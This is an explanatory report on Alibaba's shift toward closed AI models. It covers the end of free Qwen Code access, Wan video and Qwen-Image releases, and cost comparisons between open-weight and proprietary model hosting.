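A programmer who already owns a suitable graphics card has little reason to pay for Plus, at least for ordinary bug fixes. Businesses may see it differently, because a few extra benchmark points can be worth far more than the tokens cost. Suppose an agent reads two million tokens and writes 50,000 for each task. At Alibaba's list prices, ignoring discounts for cached text, a task costs $2.99 with Max-Preview and $1.38 with the 27B. Over 100 tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro, Max-Preview would cost $161 more than the 27B and solve about four more tasks. That works out to roughly $42 for each additional task solved, which is less than many companies pay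 for an hour of a programmer's time.

However, the same task costs $1.15 with Plus, and Max-Preview did only slightly better than Plus in Artificial Analysis' tests. Alibaba's most expensive model therefore had to compete with the cheaper Plus as well as with the free open models.

Plus was better and cheaper than the 27B on Alibaba's service, so customers who rent access had reason to choose it whether or not its weights were public. Keeping the weights closed mattered because it stopped other companies from hosting the model. Artificial Analysis counts one company that sells access to Plus, four for the 27B and eight for the 35B-A3B. Withholding the weights of its top models can protect Alibaba's income by preventing customers from renting the same models elsewhere, but it does much less to turn people who run small models at home into customers.

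Max-Preview's lead over the open models also didn't last long. In mid-August, Willison (2026) reported the next 27B model's score in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That score is at least as high as Max-Preview's on either version of the index, and Willison runs the model on his laptop. OpenRouter then scheduled Max-Preview's withdrawal for 9 October and advised users to move to Qwen3.8 Max. To keep charging for a lead over its own open models, Alibaba has to update its closed models every few months or publish good small models less often.

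## The end of free access to the Qwen Code programming tool

Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April 2026 without releasing its weights, but programmers could use the model for free through Qwen Code, the company's coding tool. Alibaba ended the free service on 15 April, after which most people who wanted to write software with the model every day had to pay.

### The program and the model behind it

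Qwen Code runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The Qwen team adapted it from Gemini CLI, a similar open-source tool from Google. The user starts it inside a project folder and describes a job in ordinary language. The program sends the request and the relevant code to a language model, which responds with a next step, such as reading another file, changing a few lines or running the tests. Qwen Code carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. The user has to give permission before the program creates or runs files, according to Alibaba Cloud's customer guide, *Qwen Code* (2026).

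Qwen Code is an open-source program that relies on a separate language model, which can be one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or one on the user's own computer. Until April, Alibaba also let users send requests to Qwen models on its servers for free, and only this service ended. Headlines such as "Free Qwen Is Dead" did not clearly distinguish the service from the program, as Sean pointed out in *Is Qwen Code Still Free?*, a post for the software company Inventive HQ.

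### How the free sign-in worked

Companies that sell access to models normally give each customer an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill. Qwen Code offered a simpler option through OAuth, the standard behind "Sign in with Google" buttons, which lets a program act for a user without receiving their password.

The first time it ran, Qwen Code opened a login page in the browser. The user logged in with a Qwen Chat account or scanned a QR code, and did not need a credit card. Alibaba's server then issued a temporary credential, which Qwen Code saved in a file on the user's computer and attached to every request. The credential identified the user's account, so Alibaba could count each account's calls and refuse any above the daily limit. Qwen Code renewed the credential automatically, so users rarely had to log in again.

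Other programs could use the same credential. Roo Code's help page *Qwen Code* explains how to point Roo Code, a rival coding assistant, at the credential file that Qwen Code saves. The developer gustavodiasdev offered an add-on for the coding agent OpenCode, *Qwen Code OAuth Plugin for OpenCode*, and advertised 1,000 free requests a day to "coder-model", a name that by then referred to Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba was therefore also paying for computing used through other companies' tools.

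### From 2,000 calls a day to none

The free allowance was probably 2,000 calls a day at first, and Alibaba seems to have halved it, with little publicity, some time before the end of March 2026. Roo Code gives the 2,000 figure and describes it as promotional, and the front page of Qwen's documentation for the tool, *An open-source AI agent*, still advertised it in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud's guide of 30 March gives 1,000. ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026) says the allowance was 1,000 from the start, in August 2025, but an AI agent wrote that article and Qwen's own page is better evidence.

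Alibaba cut the free allowance to 100 calls a day on 13 April and closed the free tier on 15 April. Qwen lists both changes on the project's GitHub page. The 13 April notice gave readers of that page two days' warning of the closure, according to a developer's post on the Chinese site Juejin, *Qwen Code免费额度到期后变更策略* ("What to change after Qwen Code's free quota expires").

According to ai-suka, new users could no longer choose the free login, while those already signed in saw a warning each time they started the program and could keep using it until Alibaba's servers rejected their credentials. The developers kept the login code so that they could use it for paid plans later.

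Sean quotes a policy notice on GitHub that attributes the closure to "a product strategy adjustment to better manage the free tier usage and costs". Cost was therefore at least part of the reason, but it is unclear from the quote whether Alibaba mainly wanted to spend less or to turn free users into paying customers. Neither the GitHub page nor the weekly update in which Qwen announced the closure gives a reason.

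Qwen's notices pointed users to several replacements:

- **An API key from Alibaba Cloud**, which bills by the token. The weekly update recommended this option.
- **The Coding Plan**, Alibaba Cloud's subscription for programmers. It also covers open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax.
- **Another provider**, such as OpenRouter or the American host Fireworks AI.
- **A model on the user's own computer**, which needs neither a key nor an account.

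Alibaba was also withdrawing Lite, the smaller version of its subscription. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview* records that Lite stopped accepting new customers on 20 March and renewals ended on 13 April, the same day as the cut to 100 free calls. Free users who wanted an Alibaba subscription could therefore choose only the Pro plan, which cost 200 yuan a month in China or $50 elsewhere.

### Why coding agents are expensive to give away

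A chatbot often answers a question with one call to the model, while Alibaba Cloud estimates that a coding agent makes 5 to 10 calls for a simple task and 10 to 30 or more for a complex one. The agent resends the growing record of its work with each call, so the cost rises faster than the number of calls.

In a hypothetical task of 20 calls, the first call sends 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each later call sends 2,000 more than the one before. The last call sends 48,000 tokens, and the 20 calls together send 580,000. A task of 40 calls would send 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many for twice the number of calls.

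Caching reduces the cost of this repetition. The reseller LLM Gateway lists cached input for Qwen3.6-Plus at a tenth of the normal price. Users can also shorten the record. Qwen Code has a command that replaces the conversation so far with a summary, and Alibaba Cloud's guide advises against starting the program in a folder with too many files.

Free users had little reason to limit the tokens they sent in each call, because Alibaba counted their calls, not their tokens. A call with 200,000 tokens of code, which would cost ten cents at list prices, used no more of the allowance than a call with 2,000 tokens, which would cost a tenth of a cent.

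### What the full allowance would cost

If a developer used all 1,000 daily calls for a 30-day month on tasks like the 20-call example, and each call produced 500 output tokens, they would complete 50 tasks a day, or 1,500 a month, using 870 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The table gives the monthly cost at Qwen3.6-Plus list prices, first without caching and then with the cached rate for all repeated text. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* shows that customers in Singapore pay 87% more than those in Beijing for the same model.

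| Way of paying | Singapore | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| By the token, no caching | $480 | 1,920 yuan |
| By the token, perfect caching | $121 | 484 yuan |
| Coding Plan Pro | $50 | 200 yuan |

Real bills would fall between the first two rows, since caches expire and agents sometimes rewrite the record. Either way, anyone who used the full allowance would do better with a subscription. The Pro plan allows up to 90,000 calls a month, three times as many as this developer makes.

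Few people probably came close to the limit of 1,000 calls a day. Ludditus' *The free AI coding agents are getting scarce* (2026), a blogger's account of the closure, reports two sessions of 117 and 355 calls and no day when the blogger reached the limit. At the example's average cost per call, the longer session would cost between $1.43 and $5.68, depending on caching. A hobbyist with one such session a week would pay about $6 to $25 a month by the token, less than the price of a $50 subscription. The subscription would save money only above roughly 100 calls a day without caching, or 400 with it.

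These sums use Alibaba's list prices, and its own costs are presumably lower. Even so, a free tier can quickly become expensive. At those prices, ten thousand people using the full allowance would have consumed $1.2 million to $4.8 million of service a month.

The subscription exposes Alibaba to a milder version of the same problem. Someone who made all 90,000 calls would get service worth at least $360 for $50, so the plan depends on most subscribers using far less. Its rules forbid automated scripts and shared accounts. Alibaba also limits the number of subscriptions and releases new ones each morning at 9:30, which suggests that it was short of computing capacity as well as wanting more revenue. The terms also let Alibaba use subscribers' requests and the model's answers to improve its models.

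### How users responded

Ludditus was furious, mainly about the lack of warning. The blogger had missed the cut to 100 calls, had seen nothing about it in the program, and learned of the closure from an error message while trying to fix a bug. Ludditus concluded that Alibaba cannot be trusted and that a paid plan would be no safer, since a company can cancel a paid account as abruptly as it can end a free offer.

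Running a model locally did not help the blogger Ludditus, because the largest version of Google's open Gemma 4 that would fit on the blogger's laptop had about 4 billion parameters and produced six tokens a second. Ludditus switched to Gemini CLI, which still had a free tier, but its limit stopped one session after 211 calls and another after 239.

This is one person's experience, and other users seem to have treated the closure as a nuisance to work around. The Juejin post, for example, lists the settings for connecting Qwen Code to OpenRouter.

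Other companies were also reconsidering what they charged programmers. A week later, Willison (2026) reported that GitHub had changed its individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant. On the same day, Anthropic changed its price page in a way that suggested Claude Code would cost $100 a month, but soon reversed the change.

### What stayed free

Qwen Code users still had a free hosted option because Alibaba had published the weights of earlier models, including the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, which OpenRouter offered at no charge. Sean gives the limit as about 50 calls a day, or 1,000 for anyone who had ever bought $10 of credit. A programmer could therefore regain the old daily limit with a single $10 purchase, though with an older model than Qwen3.6-Plus.

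People with better hardware than Ludditus could run a model themselves. Sean recommends Qwen3-Coder-Next, which needs about 46 gigabytes of memory when compressed. In the week after the closure, Alibaba published the two open Qwen3.6 models, which were newer and which people could also connect to Qwen Code without a daily limit.

Alibaba itself continued to offer free trials. On 1 April, Alibaba Cloud's price list included a million free tokens per model for new international customers, valid for 90 days. That is not enough for two of the 20-call tasks above. By late November, the corresponding list included free tokens for its main Qwen models only in Beijing. Qwen Cloud's *Free quota* describes a trial on a separate Alibaba site, for which new customers must register a bank card or PayPal account.

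A larger offer came in June through Qoder, another of Alibaba's coding tools. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026) announced that all users would get 200 free calls a day to Alibaba's newest closed flagship from 1 to 22 June, enough for ten tasks of 20 calls each. The offer was limited to one account per computer, and calls beyond the daily limit were half price. Alibaba was still willing to attract programmers with temporary free access to its best model, but it now set an end date in advance and kept the offer inside its own products.

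Ordinary chat remained free. Anyone with an account could use Qwen3.7-Max in Qwen Chat, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, though programmers using it that way would have to copy code back and forth by hand. In August Alibaba also began charging for heavier use of its consumer app. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen app introduces paid office assistant plans up to RMB1499* (2026) lists three plans, at 19, 49 and 128 yuan a month, that raise the limits on office tasks, while basic use remains free.

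## Qwen image and Wan video models

Alibaba closed its best video models about half a year before it closed Qwen3.6-Plus. It published the weights of Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2, its video generators from early and mid-2025, but since September 2025 it has offered each new numbered version only as a hosted service. Its Qwen-Image models were open until the end of 2025, closed from February 2026, and downloadable again from September under a licence that forbids commercial use.

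### The Wan video models

Wan models generate video by diffusion. The model trains on clips with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's prompt. It works on all the frames together so that a face, for example, stays the same from one frame to the next. This takes far more memory and computation than generating a single picture.

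Alibaba published four Wan 2.1 models in February 2025 and an editing model in May. By the time Wan 2.2 came out in July, people had downloaded them 5.4 million times, according to Alibaba Cloud. The smallest had 1.3 billion parameters and needed about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming cards have.

The larger Wan 2.2 models are mixture-of-experts models that divide the work by stage, according to the Wan team's model card. One expert removes noise in the early steps, when the layout of the scene takes shape, and another adds detail in the later steps, so only 14 billion of the 27 billion parameters are active at any step. Alibaba also published a 5-billion-parameter version for use on a single consumer graphics card. It works on a compressed form of the video with one sixty-fourth as much data, and makes a five-second 720p clip in several minutes.

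| Model | Date | Access | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | February 2025 | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28 July 2025 | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan2.2-Animate | 19 September 2025 | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.5 | September 2025 | Hosted only | None |
| Wan 2.6 | About December 2025 | Hosted only | None |
| Wan 2.7 (video) | April 2026 | Hosted only | None |
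| Wan-Dancer | 17 July 2026 | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | 6 August 2026 (beta), 24 August (full launch) | Hosted only | None |
| Wan2.2-Animate-2 | 7 August 2026 | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| HappyWan | By 8 December 2026 | Hosted | Not stated |

The dates for Wan 2.5 and 2.6 come from companies that resell the models. There is better evidence that the weights have not been released. Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) reports that on 20 August, none of the 27 models on Wan's official Hugging Face page or the six projects on its GitHub page had a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells access to hosted models, so it benefits if readers think they have to rent, but anyone can check both pages in a minute.

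Alibaba closed only its general-purpose generators. It still publishes specialised models, such as Wan2.2-Animate, which makes a character in a picture copy a person's movements in a video, and Wan-Dancer, which generates dancing to music. The Wan team released the first Animate model in the same month as the closed Wan 2.5, and the second a day after the Wan 3.0 beta. Both are numbered 2.2, so Alibaba is making the old open generation more useful without giving away a newer one.

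Wan 3.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds and can turn a slide deck or spreadsheet into a video. Its successor, HappyWan, makes 45-second clips and accepts up to 70 reference items. *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026), a test by the Chinese technology site ifanr, compares the API prices of HappyWan's standard and Prime versions.

### Qwen-Image and Wan2.7-Image

Alibaba develops image generators under both names, Qwen and Wan.

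| Model | Date | Access | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 19 August 2025, with two updates by December | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 10 February 2026 | Hosted only | None |
| Wan2.7-Image and Image-Pro | 1 April 2026 | Hosted only | None |
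| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 20 September 2026 | Download | Qwen Research License, non-commercial |

The first Qwen-Image had 20 billion parameters and was a 54-gigabyte download (Willison, 2025, *Qwen-Image*). It was unusually good at rendering legible text in images, particularly Chinese text. Its successor, Qwen-Image-2.0, generates and edits images, and the part that draws them has only 7 billion parameters. Its small size made it attractive to people with ordinary graphics cards, but Alibaba limited access to an invitation-only API and a free demo.

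Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0 without open weights, a departure from its earlier practice. The model card by Qwen (2025) dates the first Qwen-Image's launch and weights to the same day. The Decoder reported that those weights came about a month after launch, and so thought open weights were likely to follow for Qwen-Image-2.0 too. On the Hugging Face page for the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, one reader asked whether the model would ever be open. Another put the chances at 50/50 and pointed out that Alibaba had not opened Qwen3.5-Omni.

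Wan2.7-Image was one of Alibaba's three closed releases at the start of April. Alibaba Cloud (2026) presented it as a tool for professionals, who can specify a brand's exact colours, supply nine reference pictures and get up to 12 images from one request. The reseller 302.ai lists it at $0.03 an image, under the title *wan2.7-image* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's official service page, also titled *wan2.7-image*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so customers cannot train the model on pictures of their own products.

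Alibaba returned to downloadable image models with Qwen-Image-2.1, which can produce transparent backgrounds and combine up to ten reference pictures. It runs on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, and takes less than 30 seconds per image, according to Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) calls the model open source, but its licence allows only non-commercial use, whereas four earlier Qwen-Image models had an Apache licence (Cornelißen, 2026, *Modell-News*). A design studio can try the new model on its own computers but needs a separate licence from Alibaba for paid work. Without one, it can use the older models, which are weaker but still under Apache.

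### The report about Civitai

*The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), an article in the newsletter AI Central, reported on 9 April 2026 that newer Qwen image and Wan video models were appearing on Civitai but not on Hugging Face. If Civitai had been hosting their weights, Alibaba would still have been giving its new models away.

Civitai is a website for people who make pictures and videos with AI. Members upload model files, many of them altered versions of published models, for others to download. Users can also pay credits to generate pictures or clips from a prompt on the site. For closed models, Civitai sends the prompt to an outside company's API and never holds the weights, so a model can be available on Civitai even if no one can download it.

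Dates on the site can also mislead. The listing that Civitai moderator theally (2025) posted as *Qwen-Image* in August 2025 contains the original model, but it shows an update on 12 February 2026, two days after Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0. A visitor who saw only the name and the update date could easily take it for the new model.

Later in the article, Jordamøn writes that the models available on Civitai are "community fine-tunes and quantizations of the older open weights", meaning versions that users have trained further or compressed. This contradicts the article's opening and is much more plausible, because hobbyists copy new weights quickly. Unsloth, for example, offers its compressed copies of Qwen-Image-2.1 on Hugging Face as *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*. If the weights of Wan 2.7 or Qwen-Image-2.0 had been on Civitai in April, copies would almost certainly have spread to other sites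 within days. Any newer version that users found there was most likely hosted generation.

False reports of open Wan models continued after April. Atlas Cloud found web pages describing Apache-licensed Wan 3.0 weights in two sizes, with 4K output. No such weights exist, and Alibaba's own service has a maximum resolution of 1080p.

### Why Alibaba may have closed media models earlier

Alibaba's announcement of Wan2.7-Image does not explain why the weights are unavailable, so any explanation has to rest on prices, download figures and timing.

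Alibaba had less to lose by closing Wan than by closing its language models. Jordamøn puts combined downloads of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 at over 30 million, about 3% of the 942 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen language models. Relatively few people can run the best open version, since Wan's instructions recommend a graphics card with at least 80 gigabytes of memory for the larger Wan 2.2 models. Developers build language models into many kinds of software, whereas many users of a video model probably only want the finished clip.

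Finished clips are easy to sell. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026) lists Wan 3.0's prices as 0.3 yuan per second at 480p, 0.6 at 720p and 1.2 at 1080p. A 30-second clip at 1080p costs 36 yuan, as much as three million output tokens from Qwen3.6-Plus. Outside China, the same clip costs $6, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026). Video also takes much more computation than text, so it is not necessarily more profitable. Customers often pay for several attempts, however. Atlas Cloud considers one usable take in three optimistic for a difficult scene, and at that rate a usable clip costs 108 yuan.

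Closing the weights also protects the price by keeping out competing hosts, as with Qwen3.6-Plus. Atlas Cloud charges $0.03 per second for Wan 2.2 at 720p, while a Wan 2.7 clip at 1080p cost $0.15 per second. A better model and a sharper picture explain part of the difference, but competition between hosts probably also keeps the price of Wan 2.2 down. Alibaba lets other companies sell its closed models on terms it sets. *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0* (文少, 2026) lists four outside platforms that offered Wan 3.0 from the day of its full launch.

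Alibaba's main Chinese rivals in video also kept their models closed. ChinaTalk names ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 as globally competitive proprietary models and attributes the wider move to closed models to the need for revenue. Those two versions came out in early 2026, months after Alibaba closed Wan 2.5, so they cannot have prompted that decision. But ByteDance and Kuaishou were already selling access to earlier versions in 2025, so Alibaba could see that people would pay for a video model they could not download. Investors also took Kling seriously as a business. In July 2026, Kling was again reported to be planning to raise $3 billion, according to a headline listed beside 第一财经's *阿里云：视频生成模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026).

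Misuse is a less convincing explanation. Hobbyists were making pornography with Wan 2.1 about 24 hours after its release, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. A hosted service can refuse such requests, but developers can't control how people use a model once they have downloaded it. Alibaba still published the more capable Wan 2.2 five months later.

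The commercial explanation fits the releases best. Alibaba sells its newest general video models and gives away specialised ones built on an old version. Similarly, its licence for Qwen-Image-2.1 lets hobbyists use the model for free but requires businesses to ask for permission.

### What users of local tools lost

People who run Wan at home often use ComfyUI, a program where they set up image or video generation by connecting the steps in a diagram. Many also use LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model to produce a particular face, style or movement. Making a LoRA requires access to the model's weights, and users cannot load one made for Wan 2.2 into a hosted Wan 2.7.

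These users were eager for Wan 2.5 because it could generate sound along with the picture. MindStudio, a company that resells the model, describes Reddit discussions with hundreds of upvotes in which people asked for the weights or said they were waiting for them. Over 100 developers upvoted a similar request on GitHub, according to Jordamøn, but Alibaba has not released the weights.

The gap has since widened. Wan 2.2 makes silent clips, typically five seconds long and at most 720p. Wan 2.7 makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 1080p, and Wan 3.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds. Users of the newer models must send their material to a server, accept the provider's content rules and pay for failed attempts, which use only time and electricity when the model runs at home.

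Researchers still build on the older open models. In November 2026 Apple released *FastFrames-L*, which its model page describes as a video generator made from the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1. It needs only two denoising steps, so it can produce 480p video quickly enough for interactive use.

People who run video models locally and want sound can now use models from other companies. In August 2026 Lightricks published LTX-2.5, a 22-billion-parameter model that generates video and audio together and is free for organisations with less than $10 million in annual recurring revenue. In October Pika Labs released Pika-H3-Flex, which turns images into video with stereo sound. It runs at up to 768p on a user's own machine, but gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that higher resolutions require Pika's paid service.

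## How a lab earns money from open and closed models

A lab pays once to train a model, then pays for computing each time someone uses it. If the lab publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can sell the same model without paying for the training. Closing Qwen3.6-Plus and the Wan video models makes commercial sense for Alibaba only if keeping those companies out is worth more than what open weights would bring in other ways.

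### Training costs and serving costs

Training costs the same whether ten people use the model or ten million. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives an estimate of about $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026. It also cites the $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed for R1, but that covers only the last stage of training, on top of a base model DeepSeek already had.

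People at Chinese labs told the newsletter AI Proem that a lab's revenue is price times quantity (*Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*). Serving costs also grow with use, because every token takes up time on expensive chips. The lab has to cover the cost of training with what is left, before a better model arrives.

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and can set the price. In 2025, customers could buy Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, all at the same price. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, had 16 competing hosts. A host that didn't pay to train the model can make money at any price above its serving cost, so competition should push the price down towards that cost.

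*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Weighted by use, open models cost 23 cents per million input tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. Open models with more hosts also tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), and a model's small size can both make it cheap to run and attract many hosts. Comparing what different companies charge for the same model is more informative.

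### What hosts charge for the same model

| Open-weight model | Developer's own price, input / output | Outside hosts' price, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $0.56 / $1.80 at DeepInfra |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 / $3.96 peak, $0.66 / $1.98 off-peak | $1.30 / $2.60 at DeepInfra |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $3 / $15 | About the same at Together AI and Modal |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | $2 / $6 | $2 / $6 at six hosts |

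The market for GLM-5.2 fits the theory. The American host DeepInfra charges about 60% less for the model than Z.ai, whose own price is given in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Sixteen companies, including Z.ai, sell the model, according to Artificial Analysis. In August the most expensive charged 6.9 times as much as the cheapest. Some of the cheap hosts, including DeepInfra, run less exact copies, compressed to four bits per weight.

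The developer of an open model can also sell it cheaply. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone host V4 Pro, but at off-peak times DeepSeek charges less than DeepInfra for both input and output. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its peak price by 350% in August and kept the MIT licence, relying on lower costs than the other companies that host its models.

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max don't fit the theory. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* points out that hosts all charge close to Moonshot's price for K3, even though they pay different prices for chips and use different software. It found no evidence that Moonshot dictates the price. Hosts' prices for Qwen3.8-Max match exactly. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* lists NovitaAI, SiliconFlow and Venice at $2 and $6, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Fireworks,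 DigitalOcean and Modal at the same rates.

Licences may be part of the reason, since both models require large hosts to reach a separate agreement with the developer. For Qwen3.8-Max, the threshold is $50 million in revenue over twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. But SiliconFlow still charges $2 and $6, even though it probably needs no agreement, as its 2025 revenue was only about $7.7 million according to 虎嗅网. Perhaps the model is so large that a small host can't charge much less, or perhaps six rivals are too few to push prices down.

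### A customer worth $3,200 a month

*Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) gives Alibaba's overseas list price for Qwen3.8-Max as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At that price, a company that sends the model 1 billion input tokens in a month and gets 200 million output tokens back would pay $2,000 for the input and $1,200 for the output, or $3,200 in total.

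Many customers would pay less, because cached input costs only $0.25 per million tokens. On OpenRouter, 59% to 93% of the input to the open version came from a cache, depending on the host, and customers paid an average of $0.38 to $0.97 per million input tokens. At those rates the bill would be $1,576 to $2,171. The rest of this example uses the full list price.

The cost of serving this customer can only be estimated roughly. In one test in vLLM's deployment guide, *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, each Nvidia chip processed 2,170 tokens per second, input and output combined. At that speed, 1.2 billion tokens take 154 chip-hours. Assuming a chip costs $5 an hour and sits idle half the time, serving costs $1,536, just under half the bill. This customer would need somewhat more computation than the test suggests, because it uses five input tokens for every output token and the test used eight. But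 the fastest set-up in the guide reached 4,300 tokens per second, which would halve the cost.

The table rounds the serving cost to $1,600. It assumes that Alibaba starts with 100 such customers and can shed the cost of chips it no longer needs.

| Customers who move to other hosts | Alibaba's monthly revenue | Left after serving costs | Left after serving costs if Alibaba also cuts its price by 25% |
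|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $320,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| 25 | $240,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 50 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| 75 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

A 25% price cut hurts a lab as much as losing half its customers. Outside hosts can therefore hurt a lab badly even if nearly all its customers stay, because the lab may have to lower its price to keep those customers. If Alibaba had to match a discount like DeepInfra's on GLM-5.2, the bill would fall to about $1,280 and Alibaba would lose money on every customer.

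Even in the best case, Alibaba would need about 10,400 of these customers for a year, at $1,600 each per month, to recover $200 million. It would need about 42,000 if a better model replaced its own after three months.

The table probably overstates what Alibaba loses to hosts. Some of the hosts' customers would never have bought from Alibaba, for instance because they won't send data to a Chinese company. Other customers can't easily leave Alibaba, because it keeps some features for its own service. According to Qwen's model card, the published version takes only text and always reasons before it answers, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and has built-in tools.

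### What open weights can earn back

Alibaba rents out computers as well as selling access to models, so a company that downloads Qwen may still become a customer. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told students at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025 that Alibaba doesn't make money from its models. He expects open models to create demand for training and inference, which Alibaba Cloud can supply. 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) notes that customers who come to a cloud company for a model also tend to buy its storage, databases and security. Tsai says that labs that only make models, unlike Alibaba, struggle to earn anything from open models.

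It is hard to tell how much business Qwen brings to Alibaba Cloud. Kotasthane and colleagues credit free Qwen models with a significant part of the cloud unit's growth in late 2025, but they don't count the customers who came because of Qwen, and sales could have grown for other reasons. People who download Qwen can also rent chips from other cloud companies. Alibaba Cloud has about 36% of the Chinese market, so if people who run Qwen in China choose cloud companies in the same proportions as other customers, nearly two-thirds of the rent goes to Alibaba's rivals. Alibaba's share is presumably much smaller abroad, where Amazon and Microsoft also offer Qwen models.

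Publishing open models can earn a lab a reputation, which matters most when few people have heard of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that "contributing to it earns us respect". Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said that year that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that openness was for labs that had fallen behind. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, a decision Yang described as partly belief and partly strategy. He hoped that start-ups would build products on K2, such as a specialised legal agent. His 2024 argument implies that a lab should publish its models while it is catching up and close them once it leads. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen3.6-Plus fits that pattern if, as it claims, it has China's best programming model.

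Evidence that openness helps with hiring is anecdotal. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, their research team favoured open models because of what openness let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. Researchers who feel that way may prefer to work at an open lab, but this doesn't show that labs recruit better people by publishing weights.

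Outside engineers do improve open models. According to vLLM (2026), Nvidia, AMD and Inferact helped make Qwen3.8 run well on the day Alibaba published it, and DigitalOcean and Together AI tested it early. Two weeks later, Nvidia released its own compressed version (NVIDIA, 2026). Work like this makes the model cheaper to serve, and Alibaba can use much of it, as can every company that competes with Alibaba to host the model.

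It is more doubtful that outsiders also help a lab train its next model. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its costs. It attributes the rest to what labs learn from outside developers, which improves later models and attracts more users. Jamison and Yu inferred the size of this future benefit by assuming that labs choose the most profitable degree of openness and calculating how large the benefit must be to explain their choices. If some labs published weights out of conviction or by mistake, the estimate is too high. Yang said that opening K2's weights did not help Moonshot improve the base model.

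Open weights can also let a lab's model run on other companies' chips. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would "unlock" the capacity that other firms had already built. A lab in that position gives up little by letting other companies host its model, since it can't serve the extra customers itself. But it earns nothing from those customers unless the hosts agree to pay.

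Kotasthane and colleagues argue that chip shortages are not the main reason Chinese labs publish weights, because Chinese cloud companies had more inference capacity than they needed and Alibaba, which had the most computing power, also published the most models. The claim about excess capacity looks out of date. AI Proem reported in spring 2026 that demand at Chinese labs exceeded chip supply, and Alibaba was rationing its coding subscriptions at about the same time. The point about Alibaba is stronger, because a shortage can explain why Moonshot wanted hosts for K3, but Alibaba was already publishing models when it had spare capacity.

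### How size changes the calculation

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, though it uses only 95 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the full set needs about 2.4 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times as much as a 24-gigabyte gaming card holds. The published files are slightly larger than this sum suggests, and a server needs working memory as well. vLLM gives these requirements for Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip with 268 gigabytes of memory:

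| Bits per weight | Size of the files | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 terabytes | 24 |
| 8 | 2.5 terabytes | 16 |
| 4 | 1.5 terabytes | 8 |

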